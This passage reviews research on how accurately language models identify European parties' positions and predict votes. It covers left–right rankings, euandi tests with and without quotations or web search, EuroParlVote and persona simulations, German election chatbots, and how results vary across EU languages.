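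Evidence covering many smaller countries comes from a simpler task, judging which of two parties is further to the right. In *Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to do this for every pair of European parties in their data, at the time of each European Parliament election from 1979 to 2019. They gave the model only the parties' countries and their names in the original language. They asked about each pair seven times and kept the most common answer.

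They then used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method that turns pairwise choices into a scale. It gives each party a score, s, so that:

P(party i is judged further right than party j) = exp(sᵢ) ÷ (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

Two parties with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being judged further right. If one party's score is a point higher, its chance is 73%. The method finds the scores that best fit all the judgments, so it can compare an Estonian party with a Portuguese one even though no voter chooses between them.

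Di Leo and colleagues compared the resulting scale with the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place parties from left to right. The correlation was 0.78 for 2009, where 1 would be a perfect match, and similar in other years. The scale matched voters' placements somewhat less closely, and the content of party manifestos less closely still. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, did better than GPT-3.5, while some other open models were unsuited to the task.

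The model's agreement with party manifestos was lower in Southern European and Slavic-speaking countries, but its agreement with experts and voters held up across regions. Di Leo and colleagues conclude that the model captures a party's reputation more than its policies. Such a model could correctly rank two Slovenian parties from left to right and still mislead a voter about what either would do on housing.

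Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the left–right test with newer models. The open-weight Qwen3.8-27B did worse than JEV, a commercial model that returns a choice and its probability without writing any text. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost closed model, did about as well as JEV. However, Qwen's probabilities were less extreme than Luna's. In the party comparisons, 16% of Qwen's were below 1% or above 99%, compared with about 74% of Luna's. Less extreme probabilities could be useful in an election guide, which could withhold low-confidence answers.

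Ranking parties correctly is also easier than identifying a single party's position. When Attia and Chudziak asked models which of four parties put the most emphasis on an issue, the models were right 58.1% of the time, against 22.2% for always naming the same party. When asked for one party's level of emphasis, they were right only 22.4% of the time, against 37.9% for always choosing the lowest level. The test measured emphasis rather than support, and none of the countries was European, so the figures don't carry over to euandi. But they are a reason not to treat a good left–right ranking as proof that a model can answer questions about individual policies.

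### Whether broad parties are harder for anyone to predict

Chalkidis and Brandl suggest that Llama Chat did badly on EPP parties because their positions are inherently hard to predict. A party that brings together business owners, churchgoers and rural voters has to compromise, so its position on an issue may not follow from any single ideology. If that explains the gap between parties, people should also find EPP parties' positions hard to predict.

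The two researchers checked this by assigning positions to German parties themselves. They matched the official answers 75% of the time for the CDU and 90% for the Greens, while Llama Chat scored 50% for the CDU and 90% for the Greens. The gap between the two parties was therefore 15 points for the researchers and 40 for the model. If the researchers' results are a fair measure of how hard each party is to predict, that difficulty explains 15 of the model's 40 points, and the other 25 come from something specific to the model.

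That estimate is rough. With about 20 statements per party, the 15-point difference has a standard error of roughly 12 points, so the explanation could account for almost none of the gap or nearly all of it. The researchers are computer scientists in Copenhagen, and specialists in German politics might have done better on the CDU. The researchers also do not say whether they worked from the parties' names or from the supporting quotations. Using the quotations would make the task easier.

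Mixtral's gap between the two parties was 27 points, so a 15-point difference in difficulty would explain just over half of it. However, this compares human results on the 2019 statements with a model's results on the 2024 ones. Mixtral also got every CDU answer right once the prompt included an expert-chosen quotation from the party. The CDU's recorded positions were therefore clear enough, but the model lacked information about them.

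The explanation fits other parties poorly. The S&D is a "big tent" too, yet Llama Chat scored 26 points higher on its parties than on the EPP's. In the 2024 test, Mixtral scored above 80% on all three large centre-left parties and on Spain's Partido Popular, which belongs to the EPP. It scored only 70% on the FDP, a small German party with a fairly consistent free-market programme.

*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) offers some support from Czechia. It had models simulate how Czech voters with different backgrounds would vote, then used the results to estimate how similar the parties appeared to be. The estimates from GPT-4o largely matched those of the Chapel Hill experts, with the clear exception of Spolu, an alliance of three centre-right parties. That mismatch may come from the study's choice to place Spolu at the simple average of its members' positions.

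How far a party is from the line between "agree" and "disagree" may matter more than how broad it is. If a model places the Greens slightly too far to the right on climate policy, it will still label them as supporters of renewable energy. The same error could change its answer for the CDU from "tend to agree" to "tend to disagree". This would help explain the low scores for the CDU, Forza Italia and the FDP, but not the higher scores for the SPD and the Partido Popular.

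Researchers could test how much of a model's score comes from reputation by comparing it with the score of a simple rule that predicts each party takes the position held by most other parties in its European political group. If Mixtral did no better than the rule on the CDU, there would be little reason to think its answers drew on anything specific to the party. The euandi record contains the positions needed for this test in all 27 countries.

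## Reasoning from a supplied statement, speech or web page

A name-only test does not show why a model gets a party's position wrong. Repeating the question with evidence in the prompt makes it a political reasoning task and helps to explain the mistake.

| Name only | With evidence | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The model lacked the information |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model misread the evidence, or the evidence is unclear |
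| Right | Right | The model already knew the position or guessed it |
| Right | Wrong | The evidence misled the model, or the first answer was a lucky guess |

Most studies publish only average scores, which don't show how many answers fall into each row. A nine-point rise could mean that the evidence corrected nine answers in every hundred, or that it corrected fifteen and made six right answers wrong. Averages can still help explain a gap between two parties. If evidence removes the gap, it probably came from missing knowledge.

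### Quotations without a party name

In their 2019 euandi test, Chalkidis and Brandl showed Llama Chat the quotation behind each recorded position. They introduced it with "Someone said" and asked whether that person would agree with the statement. Llama Chat was English-only, so they used machine translations of the German, French and Greek quotations.

| Group | Name only | Quotation only | Change |
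|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 47.6% | 59.1% | +11.5 |
| S&D | 73.3% | 85.6% | +12.3 |
| Greens/EFA | 81.3% | 90.5% | +9.2 |
| GUE/NGL (left) | 78.5% | 83.1% | +4.6 |
| ID (far right) | 67.7% | 56.0% | −11.7 |
| Average | 69.7% | 74.9% | +5.2 |

Without the far-right group, the average rise would be more than nine points. The EPP parties gained as much as most groups, so missing knowledge explains part of their low score. But even with the party's own words in the prompt, Llama Chat got two in five of their positions wrong, and the gap between the EPP and the Greens hardly narrowed.

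The ID parties' scores may have fallen because the prompt left out the party's name. The name "AfD" identifies a party as far-right, which is enough to answer many questions, while a single translated sentence may not make that clear. The fall could also be due to chance. The three parties' scores are consistent with a total of about 60 answers, which gives the fall a standard error of about 9 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. Mixtral's accuracy on the AfD rose from 86.2% to 93.1% in the 2024 test, where the prompt contained both the name and a quotation.

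Chalkidis and Brandl also reversed the question, giving Llama Chat a quotation and asking which of five parties it came from. To answer, the model must both understand the quotation and know the parties' positions. For German parties, it usually chose correctly, and when it was wrong it tended to pick a politically similar party, such as the SPD for some Green quotations. Results for France and Greece were similar, except that the model chose left-wing and social democratic parties too often. The task is much easier if a quotation mentions the party, as the CDU's 2024 quotation on gender quotas does.

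### Quotations chosen by experts

In the 2024 test, Chalkidis added the expert-chosen quotations to prompts that already named the party. Mistral's accuracy rose from 76% to 91% and Mixtral's from 82% to 91%. Mixtral, the larger model, lost its six-point lead, which suggests that the lead came from storing more information about the parties rather than from interpreting text more accurately. Both models may also have been near the highest achievable score, since some quotations are vague and some recorded positions are debatable.

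Quotations helped Mixtral more with German parties than with Italian ones. It scored about 81% on both when given only the parties' names. With quotations, it scored 94.9% on the German parties and 87.3% on the Italian ones. This 7.6-point gap has a standard error of about 3 points if the answers are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though this is only one of several possible comparisons. The Italian quotations may have been vaguer, or Mixtral may have translated them less well.

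Some of the remaining errors directly contradicted the evidence. The quotation from Fratelli d'Italia supported Ukraine's hopes of joining European institutions, but Mixtral answered that the party completely disagreed with Ukrainian membership of the EU, citing the party's euroscepticism. Mixtral also repeated its mistake about Die Linke and European integration, although the party's quotation rejected any retreat from integration. In both cases Mixtral seems to have relied more on the party's reputation than on the quotation.

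Supplying evidence can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Mixtral's score for ALDE, the liberal European-level party, fell from 85.7% to 81.0% when the quotations were included, which is consistent with one more wrong answer out of 21.

### Automatic substitutes for the expert

Experts cannot pick a quotation for every question a voter might ask an election guide, so Chalkidis tried three ways of finding or producing the extra text automatically.

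| Added to the prompt | Mistral, all parties | Mixtral, all parties | Mixtral, European-level parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% | 82% | 83.7% |
| The model's own summary and guess | 77% | 84% | 86.5% |
| Web search results | about 84% | about 85% | 86.4% |
| Manifesto paragraphs | – | – | 87.8% |
| Expert-chosen quotation | 91% | 91% | 92.2% |

The first method uses no outside information, so any improvement has to come from better use of what the model had already learned. Chalkidis asked the model to summarise the party in up to 100 words, then describe the party's likely position on the statement, and finally choose an answer with both texts in the prompt. On the CDU and gender quotas, Mixtral repeated its earlier mistake. The summary alone did not help on average (81.9%), while the guess about the party's position helped slightly (83.4%).

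The second method used the question as a web search query and added extracts from the resulting pages to the prompt. Mistral gained about eight points and Mixtral about three, probably because the pages supplied more information that the smaller model, Mistral, lacked. For European-level parties, web search did no better than Mixtral's own summary and guess.

Search also lowered some scores. Mixtral's accuracy on Vox, a far-right Spanish party, fell from 86.2% to 75.9%. When Chalkidis asked whether Spain's Socialists would want the EU to patrol its borders, the search returned one article about the government's immigration policy and another about a rival party. Mixtral answered that the Socialists tended to agree, but their recorded position was complete disagreement.

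One published score for web search is almost certainly a misprint. In Chalkidis's results by party, accuracy for Identity and Democracy (ID), the far-right European-level party, falls from 89.5% without a search to 10.5% with one. His comparison of retrieval methods lists 88.9% for the same test. He reports an average of 86.4% in both places, which fits 88.9% but not 10.5%, which would make the average 75.2%. The Five Star Movement's fall from 93.1% to 69.0% is also doubtful, because the reported Italian average requires a score of about 96%. If 69.0% were right, searching would have lowered accuracy on Italian parties by three points.

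The third method searched only the manifestos of the seven European-level parties. Chalkidis split each manifesto into 60 to 100 paragraphs and used a second model to convert each paragraph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. He also converted the euandi statement into an embedding and gave Mixtral the three paragraphs closest to it. Accuracy was 1.4 points higher than with web search, a difference of only a few answers. Accuracy for the European Conservatives and Reformists rose eight points, but that could be a single answer, because the party's scores are consistent with a total of only 12 answers. Chalkidis read the retrieved paragraphs and found they were not always relevant, which limits what this method can achieve.

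### Predicting a vote from a speech

A speaker in parliament may never state a position outright. *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) linked about 22,000 European Parliament speeches in 24 languages to 969 roll-call votes, for which the Parliament publishes each member's vote. The resulting dataset, EuroParlVote, leaves out abstentions. Its test set contains 1,548 speeches, half by members who voted for the proposal and half by members who voted against. Each model had to predict the speaker's vote from the debate's title and the speech in its original language.

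The three closed models were more accurate than the two open-weight ones. GPT-4o was right 84.2% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 83.1% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 80.6%, compared with 75.4% for Mistral Large and 67.1% for Llama 3.2. These results are weak evidence about open models in general, because the Llama version had only three billion parameters and newer models have since overtaken all five.

Predicting that members always vote the way their group usually does gives 65.3%, barely below Llama's score. Predicting that they vote with the majority of their group on the particular proposal gives 88.3%, but a model would have to know how the group voted to use this rule.

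The speeches clearly mattered. When Yang and colleagues removed them, GPT-4o and Llama predicted "for" almost every time and scored about 50%.

| Group | Llama 3.2 | Mistral Large | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUE/NGL (left) | 47.4% | 70.0% | 75.2% |
| Greens/EFA | 61.4% | 64.6% | 66.2% |
| S&D | 88.9% | 80.1% | 88.1% |
| Renew (liberal) | 86.3% | 82.5% | 88.5% |
| EPP | 81.3% | 79.2% | 83.0% |
| ECR (right) | 53.6% | 78.8% | 83.8% |
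| ID (far right) | 60.0% | 78.9% | 86.1% |

The Greens were the hardest group for Mistral Large and GPT-4o here, although they were the easiest in the name-only tests. One possible reason is that a member can support a law's aim but vote against it for being too weak. In one published example, a speaker congratulated the member in charge of a carbon border tax but complained that the original proposal lacked ambition. Gemini predicted a vote in favour, but the speaker voted against. Llama's pattern is simpler to explain, because it predicted "for" too often, which helps with groups that usually support proposals.

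These group scores do not fit the overall ones. Even if Gemini had been right about every member without a group, its group scores would give an overall accuracy of about 78%, not 83.1%. The percentages for GPT-4o and Gemini match the number of speeches per group in the development set, which is used to adjust the method, rather than in the test set. The group scores show roughly which groups were harder, but not exactly how much harder.

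Yang and colleagues also describe misreadings by GPT-4o. It treated a sarcastic remark that the Commission never makes mistakes as support. In another case, a speaker condemned a plan to repeal a ban on female genital mutilation, and GPT-4o predicted a vote against. The speaker had voted for the resolution, which opposed the repeal. GPT-4o correctly identified the speaker's position on the repeal but not what members were voting on, which the debate's title did not make clear.

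The collection covers 24 languages, but Yang and colleagues do not report accuracy by language or country. Such figures would be hard to interpret because language, country and group overlap. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 78.1% when it read its own translations of the speeches instead of the originals, and to about 76% when it read translations from two other systems. This is a reason to give a capable multilingual model the original text, but it does not show whether the model reads Estonian as well as French.

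### Predicting a vote from a short profile

The members in EuroParlVote had all spoken about the proposal. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, tried to predict how every member would vote, including those who had not spoken. They used four open-weight models and 27,770 individual votes on 47 proposals from 2024.

The prompt told the model to act as a particular member and gave the member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group. It described the proposal through speeches by the groups' representatives, which were machine-translated and had the names of politicians, parties and groups removed. The model then chose "for", "against" or "abstention".

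About 77% of the votes were in favour, so plain accuracy would flatter a model that always predicted "for". Kreutner and colleagues used a weighted F1 score instead. For each type of vote, precision (P) is the share of the model's predictions that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the actual votes that it finds:

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

The weighted score averages the three F1 values according to how common each type of vote is. Always predicting "for" gives a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1, so F1 is 0.87 for votes in favour and zero for the others, and the weighted score is about 0.67. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.793 and Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.789. With the same kind of prompt, the smaller Llama and Qwen models scored 0.728 and 0.670.

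| Group | Always "for" | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| GUE/NGL (left) | 0.521 | 0.711 |
| Greens/EFA | 0.768 | 0.867 |
| S&D | 0.909 | 0.924 |
| Renew (liberal) | 0.901 | 0.900 |
| EPP | 0.762 | 0.804 |
| ECR (right) | 0.283 | 0.592 |
| ID (far right) | 0.135 | 0.529 |

Llama's scores are highest for the S&D and Renew, but always predicting "for" does about as well on those groups. Its largest gains over that rule are for the ECR and ID. The gap between groups in the raw scores therefore reflects how often each group supports proposals more than how well the model understands its politics. Llama's score for ID also suffered because the model almost never predicted abstentions, and ID abstained as a group more often than the others.

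A separate test compared recall with supplied information. The smaller Llama scored 0.681 when given only a member's name and 0.722 when also given the national party, almost as high as with the full profile. For ID members, adding the party roughly doubled the score, from 0.222 to 0.441. With only names supplied, the model's written reasoning mentioned the correct European group at least once for 55% of Green members but for only about 9% of those in the ECR or ID. This suggests that adding the party helped because the model often could not recall which one a far-right politician belonged to.

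The arguments in the speeches mattered less. In a version of the test without written reasoning, the larger Llama's score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753 when Kreutner and colleagues replaced the speeches with invented ones that took the opposite side. Its predictions for the S&D, Renew and the Greens hardly changed, while those for the left and right ends of the parliament changed more.

### How searching can carry a gap over

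Search should help most where a model knows little, but the web has gaps too. A question in English tends to bring up pages in English. In Chalkidis's test, the most common sources were Wikipedia (14%), Politico (6%) and The Guardian (5%), and even the articles about French pensions and Spanish border policy had English titles. The English-language press covers the main parties in France and Spain, but probably has much less on a small party in Latvia. If a search finds nothing useful about that party, the model has to rely on the party's reputation, as it would have without searching.

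*PolitNuggets* (Zhu, 2026) tested models on biographies of 400 politicians, half of them members of the US Congress and half government ministers from other countries. The models searched the web over many steps for facts about each politician's education, career and family that were missing from Wikipedia. Zhu scored the results with F1, which combines the share of known facts a model found with the share of its claims that were correct.

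Two open-weight Qwen3 models each wrote biographies from memory, from their own searches and from extracts collected by another model, Grok-4-Fast. Comparing the results helps to separate how well the models search from how well they use the text they are given.

| Source of the facts | Qwen3 80B: US | Qwen3 80B: other countries | Larger Qwen3: US | Larger Qwen3: other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
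| Memory | 0.194 | 0.151 | 0.187 | 0.156 |
| Its own web searches | 0.510 | 0.412 | 0.499 | 0.440 |
| Supplied extracts | 0.572 | 0.554 | 0.621 | 0.595 |

Searching improved the smaller model's score for both groups but widened the gap between them from about 0.04 to 0.10. With the supplied extracts, the gap shrank to about 0.02. Most of the gap therefore seems to have come from finding the evidence rather than reading it. The model missed facts far more often than it made them up.

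Zhu found that models which lost more accuracy on non-English extracts also did worse on politicians outside the US. The comparison does not cleanly measure a gap between countries, because legislators and ministers have different careers and leave different records. It also covers the whole world, not just Europe.

Searching in the local language can help. For Erik Solheim, a former Norwegian environment minister, Norwegian searches led to a newspaper profile that named the schools he attended as a child. An English search might have missed it. An election guide could translate a voter's question into the language of the country concerned before searching, then answer in the voter's own language.

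### Election tools that retrieve party programmes

A tool can misstate a party's position even when it has the right documents in the right language. In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) tested two public chatbots shortly before Germany's 2025 federal election. Both used party programmes. Wahl.Chat ran on GPT-4 and also used web search, while WAHLWEISE ran on a version of Llama. The researchers asked both chatbots, in German, about five parties' positions on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements and compared the replies with the parties' own answers.

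Wahl.Chat's replies differed from the party's answer 25% of the time and WAHLWEISE's 54% of the time. In most of Wahl.Chat's errors, either its reply or the party's answer was neutral. It gave the opposite of the party's answer in about 5.5% of cases. In one of these, the FDP supported a proposal to keep allowing new heating systems that run entirely on fossil fuels. Wahl.Chat had found text about the party's support for climate-friendly technology and inferred that the party might oppose the proposal.

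WAHLWEISE's answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. The researchers first asked whether a party was neutral, in favour or against, and then only whether it agreed. In 84 cases, the tool's answer changed from neutral to disagreement. The neutral answers included replies that it lacked the relevant context, so in some cases it had apparently treated a lack of evidence as opposition. When asked whether the SPD, then the chancellor's party, supported continued military aid to Ukraine, WAHLWEISE first replied that the party had no clear position and then that it disagreed. The SPD's programme explicitly supported the aid.

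The gap between parties was small by comparison. Wahl.Chat's error rate ranged from 21% for the AfD to 32% for the Greens, and with 76 answers per party, that difference could be due to chance. The overall error rates may also be somewhat too high, because a party's reply to Wahl-O-Mat can be clearer than anything in its programme. The tools have probably changed since then. Dormuth and colleagues could not reproduce some of Wahl.Chat's answers even a week or so later.

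## What changes when the language of the task changes

Each test of party positions described so far used a single language, English or German, so none can show a language gap. Most of the evidence on the effect of changing the language comes from tasks without political content, such as dialogue games, exams and trivia. Two studies varied the language of a political task. One predicted how people would vote in the 2024 European elections, and the other rated the political histories of countries. Neither asked about the same party's position in two languages and checked the answers against the record. The official test for Danish citizenship comes closer to testing everyday civic knowledge, but the models took it only in Danish.

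### Dialogue games in all 24 official languages

The widest comparison is by Hakimov and colleagues, who had nine models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages. In one game, two players negotiate how to divide a set of items. In another, one player describes a grid of symbols and the other tries to recreate it. The same model plays both sides, entirely in the chosen language, and a program checks whether the players followed the rules and reached the goal. Each model played 400 games in nearly every language.

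A model's score is the share of games it finishes without breaking the rules, multiplied by the average quality of the finished games. GLM-5.2 finished about 88% of its English games with an average quality of about 74 out of 100, for a score of 65.6. The table shows four of the nine models. GPT-5.4 is closed and the other three are open-weight.

| Language | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Mistral-Large-3 |
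|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.8 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 54.6 |
| German | 90.7 | 67.3 | 70.1 | 49.4 |
| Polish | 89.5 | 64.3 | 62.5 | 49.6 |
| Lithuanian | 77.9 | 59.5 | 40.3 | 25.7 |
| Irish | 84.9 | 40.5 | 37.8 | 19.3 |
| Maltese | 92.0 | 45.4 | 64.3 | 12.3 |

All seven open-weight models had their lowest EU score in Irish or Maltese. In their weakest language, GLM-5.2 kept 61.7% of its English score, the most of the seven, and the small Apertus-1.5-8B kept 10.7%, the least. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, kept 80.7% and 83.0% in their weakest EU languages. Both beat every open-weight model in all 24 official languages, by margins ranging from 5.6 points in Greek to 35.8 in Irish.

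The open-weight scores broadly follow the amount of web text in each language, with exceptions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did about as well in Maltese as in English, but its Irish score was more than 40% below its English score. Larger models also do not always score higher. Mistral-Large-3, with 675 billion parameters, averaged 40.5 across the 30 languages, while the smaller Gemma-4-26B averaged 50.3. Anyone planning a Maltese service would need the particular model's Maltese score, because neither its size nor its Irish score reliably predicts it.

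Excluding the three map-navigation games, GLM-5.2 scored lower in Irish than in English in ten of the remaining eleven, so the fall in Irish does not come from one badly translated game. It still finished 76% of its Irish games, but their average quality was only 53, so most of the loss came from playing worse rather than from breaking the rules.

Some of the other low scores probably reflect faults in the games. In Clean Up, a game about sorting objects, no model scored above 5 out of 100 in Spanish or Portuguese, although GPT-5.4 scored 100 in English. Spanish was Claude's weakest EU language, but it probably would not have been without the Clean Up score. GPT-5.4's weakest was Romanian, in which it scored 13 or less in three games and at least 80 in the other eight, excluding map navigation. Hakimov and colleagues attribute a few near-zero completion rates to the software that reads the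 models' replies.

Some English scores are odd too. GLM-5.2 scored 38 on the grid-copying game in English, but 96 in German and 94 in Spanish. If it had done as well in English, its overall English score would have been roughly four points higher, and its Irish score would have been about 58% of its English score, not 61.7%.

Small differences between languages may be due to chance, because Hakimov and colleagues ran each language only once. If each of the 400 games were either won or lost, a score near 60 would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, and two languages would have to differ by about seven points for the gap to stand out from chance. GLM-5.2's lead in German over English is much smaller than that, but its 25-point drop in Irish is far larger.

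Native speakers checked the translated games in only six languages, including German, Greek and Hungarian but not Irish or Maltese. GPT-5.4's high scores show that both versions are playable, but an awkward translation could still lower a weaker model's scores more. Hakimov and colleagues left out EU-funded models such as EuroLLM, Teuken and Salamandra for lack of time and money.

### Translated exams and locally written questions

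Earlier comparisons relied on translated exams. For *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024), Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues used DeepL to translate five English tests of knowledge and reasoning into 20 European languages. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 79% in English, 75% in Swedish and 65% in Lithuanian. The tests did not cover Croatian, Irish or Maltese, two of which are the official languages in which open-weight models later did worst at the dialogue games.

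A translated exam also keeps the subject matter of the original. An American law question is still about American law when it appears in Danish. To find out how much this matters, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, gave 29 models both translated exams and tests that people had written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They then checked whether both kinds of test ranked the models in the same order.

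One of the local tests consists of 668 multiple-choice questions from the official exams for Danish citizenship and residence permits. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) includes a question of this type, which asks whether Denmark has more immigrants and descendants from Pakistan, Iran or Turkey. The translated exam and the citizenship test ranked about 91% of model pairs in the same order. (This share is estimated from the published rank correlation, Kendall's τ = 0.82, using (1 + τ) ÷ 2.) However, the two tests had only three of their top five models in common.

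Strong models tend to do well on everything, so similar rankings do not prove that a translated exam measures local knowledge. Thellmann and colleagues therefore tried to predict each model's local score from its size and its score on a reading test in the same language. They then added its score on the translated exam and looked at how much the prediction improved.

| Local test | Pairs of models in the same order | Extra variation explained | Strength of evidence |
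|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and licensing exams | about 95% | 12.8 points | Robust |
| Norwegian public broadcaster's quiz | about 93% | 4.1 points | Robust |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 91% | 0.9 points | Marginal |
| Facts about Swedish people and events | about 75% | 3.5 points | Not significant |

The translated exam added almost nothing for the Danish test, and that small effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the Llama, Qwen or Cohere models. For facts about Sweden, the improvement could easily be due to chance. That test was also the only one in which models had to write an answer instead of choosing one, so the format may explain some of the difference.

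A question about a party's position on housing is more like a question about a Swedish politician than a university entrance question. A translated exam is therefore reasonable for shortlisting models for a Danish election guide, but poor for choosing between the best few. It also can't measure how much a model's political knowledge varies by language, because each comparison ranks models within one language.

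Official exams in more languages would help, but the obvious source, *EuraGovExam* (Kim, Gil and colleagues, 2026), does not give separate results for the EU's languages. It contains more than 8,000 civil-service exam questions from South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, India and the EU, which it treats as one region. It also presents each question as a scanned image, so a wrong answer could mean that the model failed to read the page.

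### The same facts in different languages

Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) also varied the question language while testing knowledge of particular places. For *MultiLoKo*, they gathered 500 questions of local interest for each of 31 languages. People translated the non-English questions into English and the English questions into the other 30 languages. Across the 11 models tested, the language of a question had a substantial effect, which suggests that facts a model learns in one language do not fully carry over to another.

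For the best models, scores could also differ by more than 20 points between locally written questions and questions translated from English. A developer who tests a Polish chatbot only on translated questions could therefore badly misjudge how well it handles Polish subjects.

*Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) tested models on facts about several countries in seven languages, including English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese. For every country, the standard deviation of Mixtral's accuracy across languages was at least 23 points. Chalkidis's 82% for Mixtral on European parties comes from English questions alone, and this variation makes it unsafe to assume that the model would do as well in, say, Finnish. The study doesn't show how large any drop would be, because its seven languages are not a sample of European ones.

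Differences between the larger Western European languages can be much smaller. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus got 63% of trivia questions right in English and 67% in French. Its scores in German, Spanish, Italian and Dutch were between 60% and 62%, with margins of error of about two points. However, models generally did worse on questions about more recent times, and an election guide deals mainly with recent events.

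*NaijaFacts* (2026) varies both the language of the questions and the country they cover, including Nigeria. Each question names a country and is scored against the correct answer for that country. Even in English, Mistral Large 3 got only 17 of 100 questions about Nigerian statistics right, and it averaged about six in Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba.

*NaijaFacts* also tested two small open-weight models that other developers had adapted to African languages, and they did far worse than the large general models. Fluency in a language did not make them accurate about the country, so training a model on extra Maltese text may not make it accurate about Maltese politics either.

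### Predicting votes in the 2024 European elections

*United in Diversity?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) is the largest political study to vary the language of the task. It used profiles of 26,047 eligible voters in all 27 member states, drawn from a 2023 EU opinion survey. In June 2024, the researchers asked models to predict each person's vote from their profile, and compared the combined predictions for each country with the election result.

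Each profile gave the person's country, age, gender, education, occupation, class and type of area. The full version added their interest in politics, left-right position, view of European integration and trust in the EU. The prompt listed the main parties and asked whether the person would vote and, if so, for which party. One profile described a 28-year-old German woman with a degree who lived in a big city and placed herself on the centre-left.

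With full profiles and English prompts, GPT-4-Turbo predicted an average turnout of 83%, but the actual average was 49%. It identified the winning party in 11 of the 27 countries. Its predicted vote shares were off by an average of 7 to 15 percentage points, with larger errors for parties that were neither green nor left-wing. On average, 8% of the parties in a country finished in the position it predicted.

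Predictions were better for Western European countries with widely used languages and worse for Eastern European countries with Slavic languages. The prompts were all in English, so this gap is between countries, not prompt languages. Differences in turnout explain part of it. A model that predicts about 83% turnout everywhere will be nearly right where turnout is 80% and wrong by 50 points where it is 33%, regardless of what it learned about either country.

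To test the effect of language, von der Heyde and colleagues repeated the predictions with native-language prompts in a smaller group of countries. This comparison could reveal a difference in Germany, France, Poland, Sweden and Slovakia, but not in Ireland, where the native-language prompt was the same English one.

Native-language prompts made turnout predictions worse, except in Poland, where predictions were already poor and did not change. For party vote shares, English prompts worked better for Germany and Sweden but slightly worse for France and Poland. The evidence does not support a simple rule that voters should ask in their own language, or that a chatbot should translate everything into English first.

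The open-weight model Llama 3.1 showed broadly similar patterns to GPT-4-Turbo, with even larger errors on turnout but smaller ones on vote shares. Native-language prompts reduced its accuracy more than GPT-4-Turbo's, and it left more predictions blank. Mistral 7B, also open-weight, could not do the task. It gave replies such as "Difficult to say with certainty", or wrote so much that it reached the output limit before naming a party.

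Some of the differences in results between prompt languages may come from the wording of the translations, since *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space* (2025) found that minor changes in phrasing could significantly alter models' simulated votes.

Changing the language of a prompt does not always change the answers. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to rate how the strength of the state and of society had changed over countries' histories. Prompts in a country's own language produced much the same ratings as English ones, possibly because the models often wrote out their reasoning in English whichever language the prompt used. This result may not carry over to an election guide, because broad historical trends are easier to judge than a small party's current policy on rent control.

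### A Czech election with a known result

*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* reports much smaller errors. The study gave four OpenAI models 3,880 profiles from a Czech survey and asked how each person had voted in the 2021 parliamentary election. The best models' vote shares were wrong by an average of about 2.5 percentage points per party, comparable to the error in the late opinion polls.

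All the prompts were in Czech, with no English version for comparison, so the study is not evidence that a model predicts votes better when it works in the voters' own language. It also differed from the European study in several other ways.

| | European study | Czech study |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 26,047 people in 27 countries | 3,880 people in one country |
| Prompt language | English, plus native languages in some countries | Czech |
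| Election | Still to come when the survey took place | Already over, before the models' training ended |
| Model's reply | One party, or no vote | A probability for voting and for each party |
| Average error in vote shares | 7 to 15 points | About 2.5 points for the best models |

The form of the reply can make a real difference. If a model thinks each of 100 people has a 60% chance of choosing one party and a 40% chance of choosing another, asking for a single answer may give all 100 votes to the first. The Czech researchers instead added up the probabilities, giving each person's vote for a party this weight:

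weight = P(votes) × P(chooses the party, if voting)

In the example, the parties would get 60% and 40% of the votes. Adding probabilities therefore avoids exaggerating the most likely party's lead, even when the model has no more information about the voters.

The date of the election probably matters even more. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for the 2021 result without giving it any profiles, its average error was 0.5 points, so it had evidently learned the outcome in training. The profiles also left out where people placed themselves on the left-right scale, although the European study found that predictions got worse without such information on attitudes. An accurate total from these less detailed profiles is less surprising if the models had already learned the approximate result.

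The models' answers varied with the profiles, most of all with education and age, so the models were not just repeating the national result. But the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, gave 61% of the people no chance of voting, the opposite of the turnout error in the European study.

### From language scores to political accuracy

A very low general score is a good reason not to use a model in an election guide in that language. Mistral-Large-3 finished only 37% of its Maltese games, and a chatbot that often breaks simple rules in Maltese is unlikely to explain party programmes reliably in that language. Even a model with a high score may get the politics wrong. GPT-5.4 scored 92 in Maltese, which shows that it can follow instructions and communicate in the language, but it could still be wrong about what the Maltese parties propose.

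General scores should predict how well a model reasons about a party's text when given that text better than they predict its political knowledge. The comparison with locally written tests is consistent with this, since translated exams predicted results on Swedish university exams much better than results on facts about Sweden. Nobody has yet tested the prediction on European parties, and reasoning about a party's text poses its own difficulties, such as recognising sarcasm.

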